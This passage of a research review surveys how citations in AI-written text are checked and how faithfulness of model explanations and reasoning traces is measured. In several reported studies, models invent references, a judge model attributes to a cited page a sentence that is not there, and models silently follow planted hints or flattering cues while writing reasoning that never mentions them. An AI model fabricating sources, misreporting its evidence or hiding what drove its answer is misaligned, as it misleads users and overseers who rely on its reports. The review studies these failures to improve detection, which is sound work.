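- *Whether the source supports the claim.* A court filing correctly cites the case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but the sentence it quotes isn't in the opinion, as Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, points out.

A judge can use a catalogue or database to check whether a cited source exists and whether the citation's details match the catalogue's record. To check whether the source supports the claim, the judge needs the source's text, often one particular page. A reference-free judge can rely only on its memory, and a title it doesn't recognise, such as the Harwick Report, could be invented or just obscure.

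### Judging references from memory

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all released between December 2024 and September 2025, to judge 100 references, half of them valid. They gave the models one reference per prompt, with its title, authors, year and venue, and asked whether a real publication matched all four.

| Judge | Valid references accepted | Invalid references rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
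| ERNIE-4.5 | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 27% |
| Average of all 13 | 30% | 46% | 38% |

ERNIE achieved the highest accuracy by rejecting almost every reference. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones (88%), so it classified 56 of the 100 correctly. A judge that rejected every reference would have classified 50 correctly. In a bibliography with 39 genuine references and one fake, ERNIE would flag the fake and about 34 of the genuine ones.

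The average of 38% is surprisingly low, because a judge with no information would average 50%. Reversing every verdict would have raised the average to 62%, so something about these references must have misled the judges. Some invalid references probably looked familiar, since those in the study's collection included real papers with wrong titles. The valid references may also have been unusually obscure. Xu and colleagues took the references from an audit of published papers, and most of those they checked by hand were ones their software had failed to find. Judges might do better on an ordinary bibliography.

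The judges were probably working mostly from memory, although they were supposed to have web search. Xu and colleagues switched search on through a third-party service, and they warn that this may not have activated each company's full search tools. Another of their experiments suggests that search did very little. When the same models wrote lists of references, an average of 52.7% were invalid with search and step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 54.8% with both switched on. GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Looking papers up before citing them should have lowered these rates a lot. The 38% is therefore weak evidence of how a judge with a working search tool would perform.

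### Clues in the wording of a reference

Fake references may differ from real ones in ways that can be detected without knowing the literature. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references written by ten models and searched for each one in three scholarly databases. Naser then tested whether a simple statistical classifier could predict the search result from features of the reference's text alone, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the year.

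The classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.876. This means that, given a random reference labelled fake and a random one labelled real, it would score the fake one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When its scores were converted to yes-or-no verdicts, 79.1% were correct, compared with 58.3% for calling every reference real.

The references labelled fake had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 compared with 2.07), and only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. These are tendencies across thousands of references, and many real ones have a single author. The patterns also vary between models. Naser trained the classifier on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, repeating this for each model. The average AUC was 0.834, but it ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini's references to 0.672 for Kimi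 K2.5's. An explainer could also lose these patterns through training.

A bigger problem is that more than half of the references labelled "hallucinated" were probably real works with imperfect details. Naser scored each database match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and labelled anything below 80 "hallucinated". A reference with a perfect title but no authors or year would therefore count as hallucinated, with a score of 60. Of the "hallucinated" references, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search checked 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real. The classifier was therefore largely detecting imperfect details, and some of the clues it used, such as a missing year, also lowered the score that determined the label.

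The AUC and the 38% aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different references and different measures. But the classifier shows that the wording of a reference carries some information about whether it will match a database record. This can help decide which references to look up first, but it can't replace the lookup, because a nonexistent reference can be as well formed as a real one.

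Checking whether several models cite the same title gives better evidence that the title is real. Database records matched 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more cited. Models tend to produce the same real titles but different fake ones. This method favours famous works, though, and could accept an error that several models share, such as the AugMix title.

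### Looking the source up

Xu and colleagues also built a program that looks up references. It searches an index of computer science papers, then Google Scholar, then the web, and accepts a reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar. They ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found that only 739 (29%) were invalid, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

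The same program did far better on references written by language models. Of 400 it flagged, 392 (98%) were invalid. The difference comes mainly from how common invalid references are. About half of the model-written references were invalid. In the published papers, the program found only about one invalid reference in three thousand, so even a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand made most flags wrong.

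The number of invalid references the program missed is harder to estimate. The team checked 400 references from the published papers that the program had accepted and found no mistakes. But that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 mistakes in 2.2 million references. The program also compares only titles, so it would accept a real title with the wrong authors or year.

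A search result doesn't always prove that a source exists. One article on hardware security appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The team found no copy of it, and its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records.

Failing to find a source is even weaker evidence that it is fake if the database is incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models on excerpts from American legal briefs, some with planted citation errors. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 was more likely to look elsewhere, and it left 33 of the 132 unresolved, which is a better answer than "fake" when a model can't find enough evidence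 to decide.

Search tools still helped overall, raising the share of planted errors that GPT-5 found from 58.2% to 84.4%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, rose only from 36.9% to 40.8%, so most of its flags were still false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had a precision of 76.1% but found only 62.8% of the errors.

Most of the models found over 80% of the citations to non-existent cases. This probably overstates their ability, because Liu and colleagues made these citations using series of law reports that don't exist. A model that knows the names of the real series could reject them without looking anything up. Citations to the wrong page were the hardest to find, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. This was partly because official page numbers are often available only in paid databases, and about a fifth of the opinions the models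 retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In some fields, checking that sources exist would catch very few bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without internet access. A GPT-5.4 judge with experts' reference answers checked the 5,140 numbered laws and rulings that the models cited. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but not supporting the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. A perfect existence check would therefore have caught only about one bad citation in 29. This is likely with numbered laws because a wrong article number usually belongs to another real article, while an invented paper title rarely matches a real paper.

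Legal reviewers checked a sample of the judge's work law by law. The judge's flags for wrong or invented citations matched theirs in 91% of cases. It never flagged an answer whose citations the reviewers had accepted, so all the disagreements were bad citations that it missed. The real share of bad citations may therefore be somewhat higher than the share the judge flagged.

The judge, GPT-5.4, also rated 90.3% of its own citations as correct, the highest share for any model. Manrique and colleagues checked for favouritism and found that the judge scored its own answers lower overall than people did. It could still miss its own mistakes, because where the reference answer didn't mention a law, it had to rely on the same memory that had produced the citation.

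#### Comparing a claim with a web page

A judge that can read the cited source doesn't have to rely on memory. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, taken from a long report on 25 topics. The researchers had deliberately damaged the claim or its citation in about 60% of the pairs. For each pair, the judges decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim.

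One claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms used to approximate a function near a point, and the cited source was an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, which contradicts the claim. A judge that only checked whether the source was on topic would accept this citation.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. F1 is misleading for relevance because 79.3% of the pages were relevant. A judge that called every page relevant would have an F1 of about 0.88, higher than six of the eight judges had. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. It ranged from 0.32 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.64 (GPT-5-mini) on relevance, and from 0.58 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 0.70 (Claude Opus 4.6) on support.

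The judges may have agreed less well with the correct labels on relevance because the criterion was vague about whether a page on the right topic that contradicts the claim counts as relevant. On support, the differences in F1 were small enough to be due to chance, even though Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Opus 4.6 scored highest on support. A human reviewer had approved every label, but both models were among the six that proposed the labels, so their leads are somewhat suspect.

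#### Right case, wrong page

Verma's legal experiment is a harder test of support. It used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Each judge model saw the passage containing the citation and the text of the cited page or case. Some citations were intact, some named a different case, and some named the right case but the wrong page.

The 14 judge configurations caught between 93% and 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong-page citations in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Another page of the same opinion usually discusses the same dispute in similar language, so the judge has to check exactly what the cited page says. These judges were given the page, unlike the models that couldn't find page numbers, so they missed these citations for lack of skill.

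Verma then tried a stricter prompt, telling judges to check any quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table gives some of the results for court opinions.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Good citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
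| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

The strict prompt made several newer judges better at telling good citations from bad, as well as more sceptical. GPT-4o mostly just became more sceptical. Verma concludes that the prompt made the judges more sceptical of everything and no more selective, but the gap between the share of wrong pages caught and the share of good citations flagged grew for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions and 11 of the 14 on briefs. Opus, for example, caught 15 more wrong pages in every hundred and flagged only one more good citation.

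The judges' written reasons could be misleading. One passage cited a page for the principle that statements must be read in context, but the page was about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, attributed to the page a sentence that isn't there. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's reasons would probably find them reassuring, but about two-thirds of the errors it missed came with a false statement of this kind.

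An ordinary text search could easily catch many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a cited page was wrong and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on that page in 92% of cases.

#### How much support is enough

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards of support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The most lenient flagged about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged up to 18%.

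They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore and DeBERTa ranked the pairs about equally well, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 (GPT-4o's was 0.87). The two differed mostly in their cutoffs between supported and unsupported. A report that 10% of a system's citations are unsupported therefore means little unless it names the checker and its cutoff.

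A checker's measured error rates may not apply to new material. DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims in the test. If it had been equally strict with the AI-written answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of their citations, but it flagged no more than 18%. The citations in those answers must have been much easier for it to accept than the test pairs.

The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues compared three of the checkers in pairs on 300 citations from the AI-written answers. In each pair, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged. A majority vote would produce a single list of bad citations but wouldn't show that the list was right.

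### Dividing the work

These results favour dividing the checks among software, a judge model and people according to which has the right evidence for each. Software can look up the source, compare the cited title, authors and year with the database record, and search the text for quotations. A judge model can then read the cited page and decide whether it supports the claim, while people handle sources that can't be found and citations that the judge flags.

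| Check | Who or what does it | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Database lookup | 2% of flags were wrong for model-written references and 71% for published papers; the share of fakes missed is unknown |
| The source supports the claim | Judge that reads the cited page | With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 missed 27% to 49% of wrong pages in court opinions and flagged 5% to 20% of good citations |
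| Unresolved or flagged citations | People | Legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the labels in Verma's test |

The figure for people comes from only 23 citations in each of Verma's two collections, and some of the disagreements may be labeling errors, since a different page of the same case can support a claim by chance. The figure also assumes that people do the checking, but in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

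Someone still has to decide how suspicious a citation must be before a person looks at it. Goo and colleagues set this cutoff using unsupported citations whose status is already known. The checker gives each one a support score, and the scores are put in order from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations using *n* known examples, the cutoff is the score in position

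k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, so people review every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. If a new unsupported citation resembles the examples, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible positions among them. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being caught, even if the checker is mediocre. A worse checker just sends more good citations for review.

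The guarantee fails if the new citations are harder than the examples. Goo and colleagues first used passages that came from the right paper but didn't answer the question, which the checker rejected easily. The resulting cutoff was meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations, but it caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in a harder set labelled by people. It also sent just 3% to 6% of the citations from two AI research systems for review, and a cutoff strict enough for harder cases would send more. Anyone using this method first needs people to find and label bad citations in the kind of explanation they plan to check.

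## Rating faithfulness from the text alone

A judge can check a citation by reading the source, but no document records why a language model gave a particular answer. A judge that sees only the question and the explanation has to infer from the wording whether the explanation matches what happened inside the model. Two models can write exactly the same explanation when it is true of one and false of the other, and the judge cannot distinguish these cases from the text alone.

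### The same explanation from two models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases like this deliberately. They edited a model to make two versions, in most experiments by stating a different false fact in each version's prompt. One version treats Berlin as the capital of France, and the other treats London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful if the first version writes it and unfaithful if the second does.

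The same thing can happen when a model counts. An ordinary model will count two fruits in a list containing a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. A model that classifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture will also count two, but for a different reason.

A judge that reads only the question, the answer and the explanation gets identical text for both versions, so its accuracy must be exactly 50% if it scores each explanation once for each version. Zaman and Srivastava were testing methods that query the model and did not try a text-only judge.

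The edits have to work, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether an edited model predicted the explanation that matched its edit better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking questions like the one about Paris, but less than half the time for a set of analogies. The fact-checking questions are therefore the better demonstration.

In ordinary use, unfaithful explanations may read differently from faithful ones, and only experiments can show how much that helps a judge.

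### Judges on FaithCoT-Bench

The best results for text-only judges come from a benchmark of reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes before its answer. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,183 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers compared how well eleven methods detected the unfaithful ones.

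Two methods used a judge model. One looked for errors in each step, and the other read the whole trace and decided whether it reflected the explainer's actual reasoning. The paper does not name the judge model. Five other methods altered the trace or the answer options and checked whether the answer changed, and two tracked the probabilities that the explainer assigned to words. The last two were baselines, one that guessed at random and one that used a measure of fluency.

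The main measure was F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A method that flags one obvious case and misses all the others has perfect precision but a very low F1. The table gives the whole-trace judge's F1, multiplied by 100.

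| Subject | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 69.7 | 76.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Algebra | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |
| Average | 73.6 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Average for random guessing | 39.8 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |

The whole-trace judge scored highest of any method in 13 of the 16 combinations of subject and explainer, and the step-by-step judge came first in two more. The largest exception was Gemini's biology traces, where removing steps and checking whether the answer changed scored 66.7, against 42.5 for the whole-trace judge.

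The judge scored a lower F1 on the two stronger explainers. Shen and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincing misleading traces. But F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the judge is just as good. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones. If 40 of 100 traces are unfaithful, it flags 32 unfaithful traces and 12 faithful ones, which gives an F1 of 76. If only 10 are unfaithful, it flags 8 unfaithful traces and 18 faithful ones, and its F1 drops to 44.

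Something like this probably explains much of the decline, because the scores for random guessing fell too. The judge's lead over random guessing was 34 points for Llama, 31 for Qwen, 32 for GPT-4o-mini and 24 for Gemini. On the logic questions, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was highest for GPT-4o-mini (0.59) and lowest for Gemini (0.30). Gemini's traces seem to have been harder to judge, but the evidence for a general trend is weak.

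Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On Gemini's algebra traces, the judge's accuracy of 72.1% and F1 of 41.6 would allow a κ of at most 0.31, but the paper reports 0.447. The mismatch may come from how the researchers counted "uncertain" answers, which the judge was also allowed to give.

### How the experts labelled the traces

The experts couldn't observe the models' reasoning either, so they read the traces and looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common was a skipped step, which made up about a quarter of the signs they recorded. The second most common was a one-sided explanation, which argues for the chosen answer and neglects the alternatives. Other signs included unexplained reversals and confidence without supporting reasons. Most of these signs are faults of completeness or step validity, which a judge can find in the text.

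One of the published examples concerns what the word "coma" originally stood for. The trace says that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it never stood for anything. The experts labelled this trace unfaithful because of "Overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", although it is hard to find a reversal in it. For another trace, the recorded reason is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". Post-hoc reasoning means choosing an answer first and making up the reasons afterwards, and the experts could only guess from the text whether the model had done this.

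The two experts' final labels agreed closely, with a κ between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But the experts reached these labels by discussing their disagreements, and they discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so the figures don't show how often two people would agree if they read the traces independently. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, since two readers can draw the same wrong conclusion from a text.

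The judge and the experts also received similar instructions. Both were told that unfaithfulness meant either reasons made up after the answer or reasoning with gaps and contradictions, and that they should ignore factual errors. A high F1 therefore shows that the judge and the experts noticed the same signs, which could happen even if those signs had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

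Some of these signs may be unreliable. If a model jumped straight to its answer, a trace that shows the jump is more accurate than one that fills in steps the model never took. A complete and orderly trace can be invented, like the bank's refusal letter. The benchmark would count the trace that shows the jump as unfaithful and probably the invented one as faithful.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They call the signs a practical substitute for the model's hidden reasoning and leave checking whether the two match to future work. Until someone checks, the ranking of the eleven methods is hard to interpret. The methods that altered the trace and reran the model mostly scored below the judges, but this could be because they detected something the experts couldn't see. Jacovi and Goldberg raised essentially this problem in 2020 when they argued against using human ratings to test faithfulness.

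*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) uses a judge model in a similar way. The judge reads a prompt, an answer and an explanation, and the paper compares the judge's scores with its own measure of faithfulness. The judge's instructions say that faithfulness is not about "writing a persuasive story", but they also ask for a "coherent causal story" and award up to four of the ten points for identifying the parts of the prompt that "likely drove the model's answer". The judge cannot find out what drove the answer, so it can only compare the explanation with its own guess.

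Researchers haven't agreed on a better way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so validating them remains an open problem.

### Correct answers and faithful explanations

The benchmark's labels show that checking the answer, though much easier than checking faithfulness, is a poor way to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

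| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Faithfulness and answer correctness are only weakly related. The experts called 77% of the traces with correct answers faithful, compared with 48% of those with wrong answers. The correlation is 0.286, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Suppose a judge calls a trace faithful when its answer is correct and unfaithful when its answer is wrong. It would agree with the experts on 809 of the 1,183 traces (68.4%), of which 605 are faithful and 204 unfaithful. A judge that called every trace faithful would agree with them on 67.1%, so knowing all the right answers would add only 1.3 percentage points. The first judge would catch 204 of the 389 unfaithful traces, while the second would catch none, but the first would also wrongly flag 189 faithful ones.

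Keeping only the traces with correct answers would lower the share of unfaithful traces from 33% to 23%. It would also discard 189 traces that, if the labels are right, faithfully set out the reasoning behind a model's mistake. Those traces would be especially useful for finding out why the model makes mistakes.

More accurate models don't always write more faithful traces. Qwen2.5 answered 88.6% of the algebra questions correctly and Llama 3.1 answered 75.3%, but the experts labelled 26.0% of Qwen's algebra traces unfaithful, compared with 22.0% of Llama's.

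These counts rely on the same labels as the judge's scores, so they can't establish how often correctness and actual faithfulness differ. *RFEval* (2026) found a similar separation by giving models reasoning that supported a wrong answer. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.090 (95% confidence interval −0.141 to 0.312). The design makes some separation inevitable, because a model that follows the supplied reasoning is faithful to it but answers incorrectly. However, the result doesn't depend on readers' impressions of the text.

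### Testing the signs against known causes

Signs in the text, such as skipped steps, could still be useful evidence, since they may be more common when a model has made up its reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some support for the idea that explanations carry information about the model that wrote them. Across 18 models, reading a model's explanation of one answer helped predict its answers to related questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

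This shows that explanations are informative on average, but not that a reader can identify the misleading ones, as a judge of faithfulness must.

To test the signs directly, researchers would need explanations of outputs whose real causes they had established by experiment. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends causal methods, such as changing the input or the model's internal activity and observing the effect. Researchers could then hide the results from a judge and see whether it gave lower scores to the explanations that misstated the cause. They could also check each sign separately. For example, a judge should ignore skipped steps if they were equally common in faithful and unfaithful explanations.

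Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) came close to running this test in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag in the question's formatting. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the researchers concluded that the hint had caused its answer. If it chose that option either way, the hint had made no difference.

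For the expert and formatting hints, they removed traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so a judge had to separate models that had silently followed a hint from models that would have given the same answer anyway. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, received the question with the hint, the reasoning, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. This is more information than a reference-free judge would normally get, since nobody tells it which outside influence to look for.

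Mirtaheri and Belkin compared GPT-5-nano with probes, simple statistical models trained to predict the same thing from the explainer's internal activity. A probe that used activity from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano for all three explainers, though only slightly for Llama. A probe that used activity from before the explainer had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading everything.

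In one case, Qwen-3-8B switched from option A to option B when a formatting tag marked B as correct. It argued for B in its reasoning and never mentioned the tag. GPT-5-nano judged that the tag had not influenced the answer, but the probe gave a score of 0.954 for influence.

The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples of the same explainer's behaviour, while GPT-5-nano had only its instructions. A stronger judge might also find clues in the text that GPT-5-nano missed. The experiment therefore shows that the explainer's internal activity is better evidence than a small judge's reading, but not how much information the text contains.

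A judge could score well in this experiment without using the reasoning. If it can solve the question, it may notice that the hinted option is wrong and suspect that the model wouldn't have chosen it without the hint. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers could compare a judge that sees everything with one that sees only the question, the hint and the answer. If both did equally well, the reasoning wouldn't be improving the judge's score.

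### Whether people can recognise unfaithful explanations

People often assume that an explanation describes how a model reached its answer. In a user study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, saw ChatGPT's responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers.

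In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) tested whether people can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Eight people rated explanations of 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Their faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the thesis's measure of true faithfulness, with every correlation below 0.03. They also trusted the explanations nearly as much when the decision was wrong as when it was right.

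The second finding is more useful. The thesis measured true faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the words human annotators had marked as the reason for calling a text hateful. Those words show why people found the text hateful, but the classifier could have relied on different words, so the near-zero correlations can't show whether the raters would have recognised the classifier's actual reasons.

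Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) avoided this problem in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by finding the causes experimentally. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the model had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the later sentence, the beginning of its changed version, and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four would cause the change if deleted.

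The 80 participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor taking longer to answer made a significant difference. On half of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct on only 40% of those questions. Agreement among readers was therefore a poor guide to what the model had used, which is another reason to be careful with labels based on it.

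One question shows why the task was so hard. It asks how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that affected it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one had no effect, perhaps because the figure was also in the question.

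The test measures something narrower than faithfulness. Deleting a sentence can change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem, and a sentence can matter even if deleting it has no effect, because the same information may appear elsewhere. Levy and colleagues treat the ability to see these connections between sentences as necessary for understanding a model's reasoning from its text, but they did not ask anyone to rate a whole explanation as faithful or unfaithful. The results depended heavily on the model. People identified the right sentence 37.8% of the time in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% of the time in Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

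## Testing faithfulness by running the model that was explained

Someone who can still run the explainer can often get the information that a text-only judge lacks. In the loan example, the bank could rerun its model with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes. If it does, a judge would only have to check whether the letter mentions the postcode.

### Adding and removing a cue

Most counterfactual tests of this kind ask multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, which works like the hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used as cues a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, and black squares marking the answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to, then asked a judge whether the model's explanation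 in each case credited the cue with influencing the answer.

The usual score is the share of "yes" verdicts. A model that credited the professor in every explanation would therefore get a perfect score, even if the professor's opinion rarely affected it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid this by also including cases in which the cue made no difference. A second model reads the explanation and predicts what the explainer would answer without the cue, which amounts to deciding whether the cue mattered. Its score is

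G-mean = √(share of influenced cases it detects × share of uninfluenced cases it clears)

If the second model correctly identifies 80% of the influenced cases and 90% of the uninfluenced ones, the G-mean is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. If the explainer always credits the cue and the second model always follows the explanation, the second model correctly identifies none of the uninfluenced cases and the G-mean is 0. Hase and Potts also have the second model predict without seeing the explanation, a comparison that Mirtaheri and Belkin's study lacked.

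The test works only on models that follow cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore the usual cues, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models still follow them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran 12 open-weight models in early 2026, which switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 of roughly 30,000 attempts.

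### How well judges recognise a credited cue

The text of an explanation is enough to settle whether it credits the cue, but judges still get this wrong. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 explanations by hand, all from cases where the model changed its answer after the cue, and found that 16 credited the cue. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they published for two judges.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-20b |
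|---|---|---|
| Explanations flagged as crediting the cue | 5 | 14 |
| Flags that were right | 4 | 5 |
| Credited cues missed, out of 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 36% |

Precision is again the share of flags that are right. When gpt-oss-20b flagged an explanation as crediting the cue, it was wrong nearly two times out of three. GPT-4o's precision was much higher, at 80%, but it flagged only five explanations, and if one more of those had been wrong, its precision would have been 60%.

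Accuracy overstates how well both judges did. A judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate, three points below GPT-4o and four points above gpt-oss-20b. Both judges missed most of the explanations that credited the cue.

The less precise judge, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 14% of the explanations, close to the correct figure of 16%, while GPT-4o flagged only 5%. The gpt-oss-20b rate was close because its nine false flags nearly offset its 11 misses. A study that needed only the overall rate would have done better with gpt-oss-20b, but by luck, since most of its flags were wrong.

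Today's best judges should do better than GPT-4o, which is old, and gpt-oss-20b, which is small. But some of the difficulty comes from the question the judge is asked, because an explanation can mention the professor's opinion in order to reject it, or mention it in passing and then argue from other evidence. Zaman and Srivastava told the judge to answer "yes" only if the explanation made clear that the cue had led to the answer. Other researchers used a less strict criterion.

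Young measured how much this matters by classifying the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the cue in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the cue served as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of cases.

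The gap was widest for sycophancy cues, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. The patterns and panel together accepted 97.3% of these explanations, while Sonnet accepted 53.9%. Of the 2,034 explanations, 883 passed only the patterns and panel, and two passed only Sonnet's check. The choice of check also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet.

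Young had no human labels for these cases and doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct. But the results show that a published faithfulness rate means little unless readers know exactly what question the judge was asked.

### Whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the cue test even when the judge makes no mistakes. A model's answer comes from a huge number of parallel calculations, and a few sentences can describe only some of what influenced it. An explanation that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful. They offer three kinds of evidence, mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models failed to credit the cue in about 80% or more of the cases where it had changed their answer.

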